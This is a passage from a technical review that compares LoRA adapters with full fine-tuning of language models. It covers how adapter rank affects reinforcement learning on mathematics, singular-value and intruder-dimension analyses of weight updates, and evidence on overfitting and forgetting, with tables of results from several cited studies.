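In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found that low ranks worked well and high ranks failed, the opposite of the problem Yin and colleagues found. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO for one pass through 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems, using a batch size of 64.

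| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 79.3% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 77.3% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 4.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 77.3% |

Rank 1 scored 2 points above full fine-tuning, which supports Thinking Machines' claim of parity, but scores vary too much between runs to show that rank 1 is better. Full fine-tuning scored 77.3%, 77.7% and 64.5% in three runs that differed only in their random seed. DoRA at rank 16 scored 84.0%, 76.6% and 62.5%, so its first run alone would have been very misleading.

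The failure at high rank is too large to be noise of this kind. Rank 256 failed again with a second seed, and more attempts per problem did not fix it. Larger batches made results worse, partly because they left fewer training steps. At batch size 256, rank 8 fell to 20.3% and rank 64 to 6.0%.

Thinking Machines had trained the same base model at rank 128 without a collapse, so a high rank alone does not cause the failure. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate for every rank, and they say that tuning it for each rank could move the point of failure. Their training also collapsed when the rate was kept constant during training, which had worked for Thinking Machines, so they used a rate that rose briefly and then fell. Their results are a reason to be wary of using one recipe at every rank, but they are weak evidence of how well each rank can perform with its own tuning.

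To earn a full reward, the model had to close its reasoning with a marker and put its result in a box. At batch size 256, the high-rank runs stayed near zero throughout, which suggests that the untrained model also scored near zero under these rules. A rise to 79% after about 43,000 attempts is easier to explain if the model could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn this format. When Kazakov and Javat trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same problems, it stayed below 4% with every adapter they tried. Pass-or-fail rewards provide almost no information when a model almost never succeeds, whatever the size of its adapter.

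### Beyond mathematics

Kazakov and Javat also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 10,000 logic problems and puzzles from the Enigmata collection. On new puzzles, LoRA at rank 8 scored 11.8%, DoRA 16.6% and full fine-tuning 19.1%. LoRA's score was less than two thirds of full fine-tuning's, a much larger relative gap than on the DeepMath problems. One explanation is that the model had seen less material of this kind in pretraining, so it had to learn more during training instead of drawing on what it already knew. But Kazakov and Javat ran each method only once and did not tune the learning rate separately for each, so the choice of settings could also explain the gap.

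None of these experiments used reinforcement learning on programming problems. The one-bit argument would also apply there, since a program either passes its tests or does not, so a rank-1 adapter should have enough capacity. It is less certain that such a small update could make the necessary changes. Morris and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics, and the result on puzzles suggests that LoRA may not match full fine-tuning on every task.

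## Analyses of the changed weights

If LoRA falls behind because its rank is too low, some evidence of this should appear in the weights of fully fine-tuned models. Several teams have therefore subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and studied the difference. Full fine-tuning changes a weight matrix in far more directions than a typical adapter does, but the task may not have needed that many.

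### Singular values and the 90% measure

These analyses use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, each with its own input pattern, output direction and singular value. Here is a small example, with a semicolon between the rows:

[2 1; 1 2] = 3 × [0.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5] + 1 × [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]

The first piece triples inputs whose two entries are equal, so (1, 1) becomes (3, 3). The second passes inputs whose entries are opposites through unchanged, so (1, −1) stays (1, −1). The singular values are 3 and 1.

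The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, which is 10 here. The first piece accounts for 9 of the 10, so one direction explains 90% of the matrix. For a larger matrix, one adds the squares from the largest down until they reach 90% of the total, then counts the directions used. A matrix with a few dominant patterns needs only a few directions, whereas a 4096 by 4096 matrix of independent random numbers has no dominant pattern and needs about 2,090, or 51% of its directions.

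### The rank of full fine-tuning updates on code

Biderman and colleagues applied this measure to Llama-2-7B at eight points during full fine-tuning on raw Python code, from 0.25 to 20 billion tokens. They examined the layer 26 query matrix in detail. The original matrix, the fine-tuned matrix and the update each needed more than 1,500 of their 4,096 directions to reach 90%.

Across the whole model they found four patterns:

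- After only 0.25 billion tokens, the updates already needed 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical adapter has.
- The number rose with further training.
- Updates to MLP matrices needed more directions than updates to attention matrices.
- The first and last layers needed fewer than the middle ones.

The MLP result may partly reflect the shape of the matrices, which are not square. Random noise in a matrix of that shape also spreads over more of its 4,096 directions than noise in a square matrix does.

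The first pattern is evidence against the idea that full fine-tuning is better because its updates have high rank. At 0.25 billion tokens, full fine-tuning scored 0.152 on HumanEval and rank-16 LoRA scored 0.143, a difference of about one and a half problems. The full fine-tuning update therefore had a high rank well before it brought a clear advantage.

### Whether high rank means that the task needs it

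Biderman and colleagues' analysis shows which solutions full fine-tuning usually finds, but they caution that a good low-rank solution could still exist. They add that reconstructing an update may take a higher rank than doing the task well, since parts of the update may have little effect on the answers.

Their comparison with random noise supports this second point. They multiplied a 1000 by 1000 matrix of random numbers by 0.1 and added it to another random matrix. The sum had nearly the same singular values as the original, and the added matrix had high rank, much as in full fine-tuning. Since random noise can also produce a high-rank change, high rank alone is not evidence of learning.

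An update that mixes signal and noise would also look high-rank. Suppose half of a 4096 by 4096 update's squared size lies in 16 useful directions and the other half is random. Capturing 90% of the squared size would then take about 1,600 directions, although a rank-16 adapter could supply everything useful in the update.

The training settings, as well as the task, can raise the rank of a full fine-tuning update. Biderman and colleagues used the Lion optimiser, which moves every weight up or down by the same amount at each step, however small its gradient. Keeping only the signs of a low-rank matrix usually produces a matrix of much higher rank. They also used almost no weight decay in these runs, and Kim and colleagues had found that weight decay can sharply reduce the rank of the update.

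The analysis covers only continued pretraining on code. Biderman and colleagues say that updates from supervised fine-tuning, which is where most people use LoRA, might have a lower rank.

One supervised experiment in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* shows that full fine-tuning can produce a high-rank update even where a very low rank does almost as well. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a much easier task than programming. Full fine-tuning scored 87.5%, and its update was spread over the equivalent of more than 400 equally strong directions, out of a possible 768. LoRA scored 86.8% at rank 1 and 87.4% at rank 16.

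### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues focused more on how fine-tuning changes the strongest directions of the original matrix than on how many directions the update has. They found that full fine-tuning mostly adjusts these directions slightly, while LoRA often adds strong new ones, which they call intruder dimensions.

They compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. An intruder dimension is a singular direction of the fine-tuned matrix whose similarity to every singular direction of the original falls below a chosen threshold. The count works like this:

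1. Decompose the original matrix and the fine-tuned matrix.
2. Take the k output directions of the fine-tuned matrix with the largest singular values. The main tests used k = 10.
3. Compare each one with all the output directions of the original matrix.
4. Count it as an intruder if even its closest match is below the threshold.
5. Add up the counts for every matrix in the model.

A direction can resemble none of the originals even though together they span the whole space. For example, a direction that mixes 4,096 of them equally has a similarity of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, to each.

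Adding a single large rank-one matrix to a weight matrix is enough to create an intruder dimension. If the added matrix points in a random direction and its singular value is larger than any in the weight matrix, that direction becomes the new top singular direction. LoRA has to make its whole change with a few rank-one matrices, so each one may need to be large.

The study covered RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, the original Llama model fine-tuned on instructions, and Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. Intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256 in Llama-2-7B and consistently at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their top ten directions.

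The rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none either, and its curve closely resembled that of full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute this to LoRA behaving like a high-rank update once its rank is large enough. A simple calculation helps explain why. If an update of fixed total size spreads evenly over r directions, each has a singular value proportional to 1/√r. Going from rank 16 to rank 2048 makes each singular value about 11 times smaller, too small to displace the strong directions already in the matrix.

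Training choices other than rank also affect how many intruder dimensions appear. In RoBERTa, higher learning rates produced more of them at the same rank. With alpha fixed at 8, even high ranks had them. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A, with all its singular values equal, and trained only B, the number dropped sharply. The main RoBERTa runs lowered the learning rate as the rank rose, with rank 64 trained at a 64th of the rate used for rank 1, so the lower rate may account for some of the difference between ranks.

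### Shrinking the intruders

To find out what intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed them after training. They took the strongest intruder in each matrix, with singular value σ, output direction u and input pattern v, and replaced the fine-tuned matrix W′ with

W′ + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

λ = 1 changes nothing, and λ = 0 removes the intruder. They then measured task accuracy and the log loss on text like the model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning had raised that loss, and the table shows how much of the rise disappeared in Llama-2-7B. All figures are relative changes, so −10% in accuracy would lower a score of 50 to 45.

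| Training data and rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Rise in pretraining loss, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Rise in pretraining loss, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA, rank 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| MetaMathQA, rank 64 | +0.3% | −14.2% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| MetaMathQA, rank 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Magicoder, rank 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Magicoder, rank 64 | +0.3% | −4.3% | −5.0% | −12.7% |
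| Magicoder, rank 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

Shrinking the intruders by 30% cost little accuracy and undid between 4% and 28% of the damage. Shrinking them by 70% undid more but was not always cheap, as the rank-16 mathematics model lost 15% of its accuracy. (Changes of a few per cent on the programming test amount to only two or three problems.)

As a control in RoBERTa, the team also shrank an original direction close in size to the intruder. This raised the pretraining loss and made accuracy fall faster, so shrinking just any strong direction does not help. The control does not show whether shrinking the whole adapter would work as well as shrinking only the intruders.

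The abstract's claim that LoRA's forgetting is "vastly localized" to intruder dimensions is stronger than the Llama-2 results support. In every case in the table, more than half of the rise in loss remained, although the experiment changed only one intruder dimension per matrix and did not remove it completely.

Intruder dimensions also explain little about why LoRA learns less. Shuttleworth and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between the number of intruders and task accuracy in either RoBERTa or Llama-2-7B. Their results mainly concern how low-rank updates damage existing abilities.

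### Unmatched directions after full fine-tuning

The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning largely disappears when the comparison includes more than the strongest directions. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, compared all the input directions in three matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B before and after training. They counted a direction as unmatched if its best similarity was below 0.9. Unmatched directions accounted for 96% of the sum of the singular values after LoRA and 94% after training the same matrices without an adapter. Shuttleworth and colleagues had also found, on the Magicoder data, that LoRA and full fine-tuning had about the same distribution of intruders when the count covered the whole matrix.

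Part of the explanation is that singular directions are unstable when their singular values are close together. For example, adding 0.02 to each of the two zeros in the matrix [1.01 0; 0 0.99] turns its singular directions by 32 degrees, which reduces their similarity to the original directions to 0.85. A change of the same size that mixes the two directions in the earlier example, whose singular values are 3 and 1, would turn them by less than one degree. The largest singular values of a weight matrix tend to be well separated, while the smaller ones are close together. An unmatched direction among the top ten is therefore good evidence of a large new component, but one further down may reflect only a small change to the matrix.

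An adapter can also disturb singular directions far from those it starts with, because its own directions rotate during training. Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, trained rank-32 adapters on an image classifier, starting each from a different block of the original singular directions. Adapters that started from the weakest directions, as MiLoRA does, changed the strongest direction more than adapters that started from the middle ones. This analysis used one trained model for each starting point.

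### How much of its rank an adapter uses

Training may concentrate an adapter's update in only a few of the directions that its rank allows. Sawada and Goyal measured this with the effective rank. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and calculate

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is r, so it is 1 when only one is above zero. The matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an effective rank of about 1.75, even though one direction accounts for 90% of the sum of its squared singular values. The two measures can give quite different numbers for the same matrix.

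Sawada and Goyal trained models on a mixture of GSM8K, Hausa instructions and Czech-to-English translation that contained about one million answer tokens. They adapted only one of the three MLP matrices in each layer. The table gives the average effective rank over three runs, with the share of the available rank in brackets.

| Adapter rank | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
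|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 (75%) | 2.3 (57%) | 2.7 (67%) |
| 16 | 9.7 (61%) | 6.8 (43%) | 9.0 (56%) |
| 256 | 145 (57%) | 101 (39%) | 144 (56%) |
| 512 | 265 (52%) | 188 (37%) | 266 (52%) |
| Highest possible (896, 2048 and 3072) | 361 (40%) | 466 (23%) | 985 (32%) |

Adapters with higher ranks used a smaller share of their rank, though in the Llama model the share barely changed between ranks 16 and 256. The number of directions in use still rose with each increase in rank. On the separate GSM8K and Hausa tasks, the last layers usually used a smaller share of their rank than earlier layers did.

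The product form of LoRA probably contributes to this. If A and B each have singular values of 3 and 1, and their strong directions line up, the product BA has singular values of 9 and 1. Its effective rank is about 1.38, compared with 1.75 for each matrix alone. Training can reinforce the imbalance because each matrix's gradient is proportional to the other matrix, so a direction already strong in one tends to grow faster in the other.

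Alpha also affects the effective rank of the weight changes. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa with adapters of rank 768, the full size of its attention matrices. The effective rank was above 100 when alpha was twice the adapter's rank but below 50 when alpha was 8. With full fine-tuning, it exceeded 400. The rank-768 adapter could represent any update to those matrices, so its lower effective rank came from the training process.

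### Whether a shortage of rank explains the gap

Sawada and Goyal tried to make LoRA adapters use more of their available directions, which should help them learn if unused directions are holding LoRA back. They added a term to the training objective that rewards a more even spread of singular values. On Qwen2.5-0.5B at rank 256, a small reward raised the effective rank from 145 to 251 but barely changed perplexity (e raised to the log loss) on the training mixture, which went from 4.45 to 4.47. A reward ten times as strong raised the effective rank to almost 256 and perplexity to 4.56.

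The reward improved learning at rank 896, where perplexity fell from 4.77 to 4.38. But plain LoRA had done worse at rank 896 than at rank 512, so something other than a shortage of rank was limiting it. A LoRA variant that limits the size of the update improved learning nearly as much, and Sawada and Goyal say they cannot separate the effect of a higher effective rank from that of a smaller update.

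Their experiments also include cases where a low-rank adapter learned at least as much as a high-rank update. Training the matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B directly gave an effective rank of 844 and a perplexity of 5.64, while a rank-16 adapter reached 5.42 with an effective rank below 10. In the Llama model, direct training gave an effective rank of 2,833 and a perplexity of 3.98, while a rank-64 adapter reached 3.82 with an effective rank of 36. These results show that an update's rank is a poor guide to how much the model has learned, but they are not a fair comparison of the methods. In the smaller model, direct training took about a quarter as many steps and used a lower learning rate.

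Low rank may still have limited LoRA in the harder case of continued pretraining on code, where higher-rank adapters clearly learned more. But Biderman and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank. With their choice of alpha, a rank-256 adapter needs only a quarter of the learning rate that suits a rank-16 adapter, according to Chen and colleagues' rule. If the shared rate was too low for LoRA, it slowed the rank-16 adapter most, and part of the apparent benefit of higher rank was faster learning.

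A more direct test would keep only the 16 or 256 largest singular components of the update from full fine-tuning on code, then run HumanEval again. If most of the improvement remained, a good low-rank update would exist, and LoRA training would be failing to find it. If the improvement disappeared, that would strengthen the case that LoRA's rank is too low, though another low-rank update might still work. Biderman and colleagues released their trained models, so other researchers could run this test without repeating the training.

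## Experiments on overfitting and forgetting

LoRA can make only some of the changes that full fine-tuning can, so people often expect it to act as regularisation, but there is little evidence that it prevents overfitting at ordinary ranks. The evidence that it reduces forgetting for the same amount of learning looked fairly strong until *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the methods over many learning rates and found that full fine-tuning could forget less.

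### Repeated epochs and small datasets

Biderman and colleagues trained on MetaMathQA for up to 16 epochs, long enough for scores on new GSM8K problems to fall with both methods.

| Method | Best score | Epochs at best score | Score after 16 epochs | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.580 | 4 | 0.569 | 0.011 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.624 | 4 and 8 | 0.595 | 0.029 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.634 | 8 | 0.594 | 0.040 |
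| Full fine-tuning | 0.642 | 4 | 0.599 | 0.043 |

Lower ranks lost less, as one would expect from regularisation, but they had also gained less. After 16 epochs, full fine-tuning and the two larger adapters scored within 0.005 of one another. The rank-256 adapter peaked later than full fine-tuning and then fell by almost as much, so LoRA seems to have delayed the decline without preventing it. The delay would not help someone who stops training at the best epoch. It is also unclear whether the decline was overfitting. General damage may explain part of it, since the models' scores on unrelated tests dropped over the same period.

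O'Neill and colleagues measured overfitting more directly, using the loss on unseen answers. They trained two 8-billion-weight models on 5,000 examples from each of their four customer tasks, for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs. In every case, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, the loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose. On the harder tasks it rose by 40 to 120%. A model with 1.7 billion weights overfitted faster.

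The size of the adapters helps explain why LoRA gave no protection here. At the rank of 64 that O'Neill and colleagues normally used, an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has more than 100 million parameters, enough to store over 200 million bits. The 5,000 answers contain at most about 15 million tokens, or roughly 15 million bits, so the adapter could store them all more than ten times over. Tan and colleagues had found that adapters memorise random sequences almost as efficiently, per parameter, as whole models do. A much smaller adapter could not store everything, but it might miss useful patterns as well as accidental ones.

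Although the loss rose, GPT-5.5's grades for the answers held steady or improved through eight epochs with both methods. A possible reason is that an overfitted model assigns too much probability to the particular wording it has seen. Correct answers in other words then get a low probability, which raises the loss, but the model may still write good answers.

New data helped more than the choice of method. In a follow-up with LoRA, O'Neill and colleagues replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with fewer passes over 10,000. The loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Even with 15,000 examples, two passes usually gave the lowest loss.

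Liu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that high-rank updates make memorising easier. They trained models on ordinary text mixed with sequences of shuffled tokens, which only memorisation could help predict. Some models used AdamW, the usual version of Adam, and others used Muon, a newer optimiser whose steps have nearly full rank. Muon predicted the next token correctly 65.0% of the time on the shuffled sequences, compared with 55.8% for AdamW, but did slightly worse on the ordinary text (88.9% against 90.1%). However, Muon had reached a lower training loss, so the difference may partly come from fitting all the data more closely. The experiment did not include LoRA.

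### The original evidence that LoRA forgets less

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In WinoGrande, it picks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and in ARC-Challenge, it answers school science questions. Guessing would average about 0.33, while lightly trained LoRA models scored about 0.645. The table shows the averages at the end of the longest runs.

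| Training data | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code, 20 billion tokens | 0.635 | 0.626 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Raw mathematics, 20 billion tokens | 0.637 | 0.627 | 0.616 | 0.618 |
| Programming questions, 16 epochs | 0.609 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.414 |
| Mathematics questions, 16 epochs | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

Training on code caused far more forgetting with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. Training on mathematics caused almost equal forgetting with full fine-tuning and the rank-256 adapter. Lower ranks generally led to less forgetting but also less learning, so these final scores do not show which method learns more for the same amount of forgetting.

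The next table gives a fairer comparison, at points where the two methods had learned about the same amount. It uses Biderman and colleagues' scores, with LoRA at rank 256. "New skill" is the score on HumanEval for code and on GSM8K for mathematics.

| Training data | LoRA: new skill | LoRA: old abilities | Full: new skill | Full: old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code (LoRA 20 billion tokens, full 4 billion) | 0.224 | 0.617 | 0.218 | 0.599 |
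| Raw mathematics (LoRA 16 billion, full 4 billion) | 0.203 | 0.620 | 0.224 | 0.629 |
| Programming questions (LoRA 4 epochs, full 8) | 0.498 | 0.631 | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Mathematics questions (LoRA 4 epochs, full 2) | 0.625 | 0.599 | 0.641 | 0.599 |

On raw code, LoRA's advantage shrinks from 0.072 to 0.018, so most of the difference in the final scores arose because full fine-tuning learned more. On raw mathematics, full fine-tuning learned more and forgot less. It also learned slightly more from the mathematics questions for the same amount of forgetting.

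The best evidence for LoRA comes from programming. At nearly identical HumanEval scores, the LoRA model scored 0.185 higher than the full fine-tuning model on old abilities. The difference remains with an earlier full fine-tuning checkpoint, which after four epochs solved about five fewer HumanEval problems than the LoRA model and had already dropped to 0.512 on old abilities. Biderman and colleagues concluded, with caveats, that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning the better one for mathematics.

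The results on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad mixture of instructions, depended on when training stopped. After two epochs, full fine-tuning retained the most of the model's earlier abilities, scoring 0.660 against 0.649 to 0.653 for LoRA. After six epochs it retained the least, scoring 0.621, while LoRA ranged from 0.629 at rank 256 to 0.657 at rank 16. Full fine-tuning was at or near its best on the new tasks after two epochs, so a user would have had little reason to train long enough for LoRA to retain more.

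Biderman and colleagues also compared LoRA with weight decay and attention dropout, two standard forms of regularisation, on the programming questions. Attention dropout randomly switches off some of the connections between tokens during training. Fully fine-tuned models forgot roughly as much with either method as without it. The rank-256 adapter learned as much as these models and forgot less.

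Those were not strong baselines, though, because both techniques were designed to prevent overfitting rather than forgetting. Weight decay in full fine-tuning pulls the weights towards zero, not towards their original values, so there is no particular reason for it to preserve the model's earlier knowledge. Penalising distance from the original model, or mixing some general text into the training data, would have been a harder test.

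LoRA models also produced more varied outputs than fully fine-tuned models. Biderman and colleagues drew 50 answers to each HumanEval problem and counted how many were different. Among both correct and incorrect answers, the original model gave the most distinct answers, followed by LoRA and then full fine-tuning. The count is crude because it treats two programs that differ only in a variable name as different. The extra variety did not clearly help LoRA solve more problems, since the rank-256 adapter never outperformed full fine-tuning, even with up to 256 attempts at each problem.

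Shuttleworth and colleagues checked whether LoRA forgets less simply because it learns less. In their RoBERTa-base models, both methods reached about the same accuracy, and LoRA still generally forgot less. But fixing alpha at 8 instead of twice the rank made LoRA forget much more, while accuracy stayed about the same. At high learning rates, a rank-8 adapter forgot more than full fine-tuning. Both settings also produced more intruder dimensions.

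All these measurements show what a model does after fine-tuning, which may differ from what it still contains. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) separates the two in small transformers. The models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar, then on sequences from the same grammar with some rules deleted. They quickly stopped producing the old patterns, but the network's internal information about them deteriorated only after much longer training. A lower score on HellaSwag could therefore mean that the model has stopped using an ability it still has, and further training might restore its use fairly easily.

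### What one learning rate per method can hide

Biderman and colleagues chose the learning rate for each method that gave the best score on the new task. This is a reasonable way to measure how much each method can learn, but it can give a misleading picture of how much each forgets. In the invented example below, the original model scores 20 on a new skill and 65 on its old abilities. Each cell gives the new skill score first and the old abilities score second, and each method has its own high, medium and low learning rates.

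| Learning rate | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, case A | LoRA, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 and 50 | 48 and 56 | 48 and 61 |
| Medium | 48 and 58 | 42 and 60 | 42 and 63 |
| Low | 42 and 62 | 34 and 62 | 34 and 64 |

The high learning rate gives the best score on the new task in every column, so a researcher who tunes for that task would report only the first row. In both cases, the researcher would conclude that LoRA learns a little less than full fine-tuning and forgets a lot less.

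The two cases differ in the other rows. In case A, full fine-tuning at the medium rate reaches the same 48 as the best LoRA run and keeps 58 instead of 56. Full fine-tuning at the low rate matches or beats both of the other LoRA runs. LoRA's learning-forgetting frontier therefore lies below full fine-tuning's, and LoRA appeared to forget less only because the researcher had trained the full model harder. In case B, no full fine-tuning run reaches 48 while keeping 61, so LoRA's restriction gives a better trade-off, though full fine-tuning would still be the only way to reach 50.

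### Full fine-tuning at lower learning rates

Liu and colleagues plotted such frontiers using real training runs. They first pretrained GPT-2-small, a model with about 124 million weights, on web text so they could measure forgetting as the rise in loss on the same kind of text. They then fine-tuned it on MetaMathQA, on the programming questions that Biderman and colleagues used, or on the Alpaca instructions. For each method, they tried a range of learning rates, saved checkpoints during every run, and measured learning by the loss on the new task.

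In the experiments, for any LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher LoRA ranks generally had better trade-offs between learning and forgetting than lower ones. If low rank itself protected a model from forgetting, the lower ranks should have done better.

They found the same when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for one epoch on MetaMathQA, in a set-up close to that of Biderman and colleagues. When they kept only the best learning rate for each method, they reproduced the earlier pattern, in which LoRA learns less and forgets less. So the two studies' results are consistent, and their conclusions differ because they compare different runs, as in case A.

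Their theory gives a simple reason why smaller updates can be a good bargain. After pretraining, the model is near a minimum of its loss on general text, where a small change to the weights hardly matters. The rise in that loss is then roughly proportional to the square of the update's effect:

forgetting ≈ ½ × average of |ΔW x|²

Here x is an input to the weight matrix when the model processes its old data. The improvement on the new task, by contrast, is roughly proportional to the update while the update is small. Shrinking such an update by 10% therefore reduces the improvement by about 10% and the forgetting by about 19%.

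Rank does not appear in the formula. A rank-1 update that responds to a pattern common in ordinary text can do more damage than a full-rank update that responds mostly to patterns ordinary text lacks. Liu and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning causes the least forgetting when its optimiser is from the same family as the one used in pretraining, and that LoRA's structure prevents it from making the best kind of update. That part of the theory needs much stronger assumptions, and they acknowledge that some of these may be too strong.

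Liu and colleagues' evidence is weakest on programming, where Biderman and colleagues' is strongest. They tested Llama-2-7B on mathematics, where full fine-tuning had already done well in the earlier study. For programming they used only GPT-2-small, which is too weak to write useful programs, so they measured loss instead. They did not test whether a lower learning rate would remove LoRA's large advantage on programming questions at 7 billion weights.

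There is some reason to think it would at least shrink. In Biderman and colleagues' two-epoch search, the best learning rate for full fine-tuning was 0.00005 on programming questions and 0.00001 on mathematics questions. Full fine-tuning forgot most on the programming questions, where the best rate was five times higher.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, isolated the effect of the learning rate. They fine-tuned four models with 1 billion weights on conversations from the Anthropic-HH dataset and tested six general abilities throughout. When runs had reached the same training loss, those with higher learning rates had lost more of these abilities, so the difference did not come from how well the models had fitted the new data.

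To see why, they measured how far the model's internal representations had turned from the original ones. Larger steps turned them further, roughly in proportion to step size, but the loss fell less than proportionally because a longer step in the same direction has diminishing gains. Suppose a step of size 1 lowers the loss by 10 units and a step of size 2 lowers it by 16. Lowering the loss by 80 units then takes eight small steps, which move the model by 8 in total, or five large ones, which move it by 10. The larger steps reach the same loss in fewer updates but move the model further from its starting point.

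(LoRA's best rate is usually at least ten times that of full fine-tuning, but that does not mean it should forget more. LoRA's rate applies to A and B, so the same number produces a different change in the model.)

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained models with 6 million weights on English until they reached a fixed loss, then on Spanish until they reached the same loss. Low learning rates during the Spanish training preserved more English, but each further reduction helped less, and low rates need more steps. The paper also found that replay, which mixes the old kind of data into the new training, allowed a high learning rate with little forgetting. A team that has the compute for full fine-tuning and suitable general text may therefore be able to limit forgetting faster with replay than with a low learning rate or LoRA.

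O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning caused similar amounts of forgetting across their customer tasks. They measured forgetting with IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. The 8-billion-weight model scored 0.78 before fine-tuning. On the support task, full fine-tuning lowered the score to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Training on one task also made the models worse at the other three, by 0.05 to 0.44 on the graders' scales.

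The learning-rate schedule also mattered. A model trained for eight epochs without lowering the learning rate reached almost the same loss as one trained with a falling rate, but scored 0.15 on IFEval, compared with 0.39 for the other. This was a single comparison, but the difference is large.

One of their results seems to conflict with the idea that a model forgets least when fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain it. Fully fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with Muon left IFEval scores 0.09 higher on average than AdamW did, although Qwen's developers probably pretrained the model with AdamW. However, models learn to follow instructions mostly after pretraining, so fine-tuning may affect this ability differently from knowledge gained in pretraining.

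### Distance from the original model's answers

If rank is a poor guide to forgetting, something else should predict it better. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose the change in the model's answers on the new task. They measure it by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each answer y to a prompt:

KL = Σ p_original(y) × ln(p_original(y) / p_tuned(y))

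Suppose the original model solves a problem by two equally good methods and uses each half the time. The KL is zero if fine-tuning keeps this balance, but about 1.6 if fine-tuning makes the model use the first method 99% of the time, even though accuracy has not changed. Supervised training can cause such a change just because the example answers happen to use one method.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested many possible predictors of forgetting on a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on a task that accepted any even digit as the label for an even digit, and any odd digit as the label for an odd one, then checked how much it had forgotten about clothing. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that each predictor explained.

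| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.96 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |

In language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The rank of the update could not explain any of it, because every method compared had produced a full-rank update. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools hardly affected the old abilities of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, while supervised fine-tuning to the same accuracy on the new task damaged them badly. A full-rank update can therefore cause very little forgetting.

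The advantage of reinforcement learning came from training on the model's own answers, which are likely under the original model. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched GRPO. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

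The relationship is weaker in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, so KL accounted for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The paper did agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

For LoRA, this suggests that low rank helps only as far as it keeps the model's answers close to the original ones. It often does, because a small adapter trained at a moderate learning rate tends to change the answers less. This also fits the greater variety of answers that Biderman and colleagues saw. But a low-rank update can still change the answers a lot if its few directions are strong, and the choice of training answers may matter more than the choice of method.

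Sawada and Goyal's measurements include cases of each kind. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on their mixture of mathematics, Hausa and translation, and measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | Perplexity on the training mixture | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA, rank 896 | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| Direct training of the same matrices | 5.64 | 16.6 |
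| VeRA, SVF and TinyLoRA | 9.7 to 11.5 | 13.0 to 13.2 |
| LoRA with a reward for using more of its rank | 4.53 | 14.7 |

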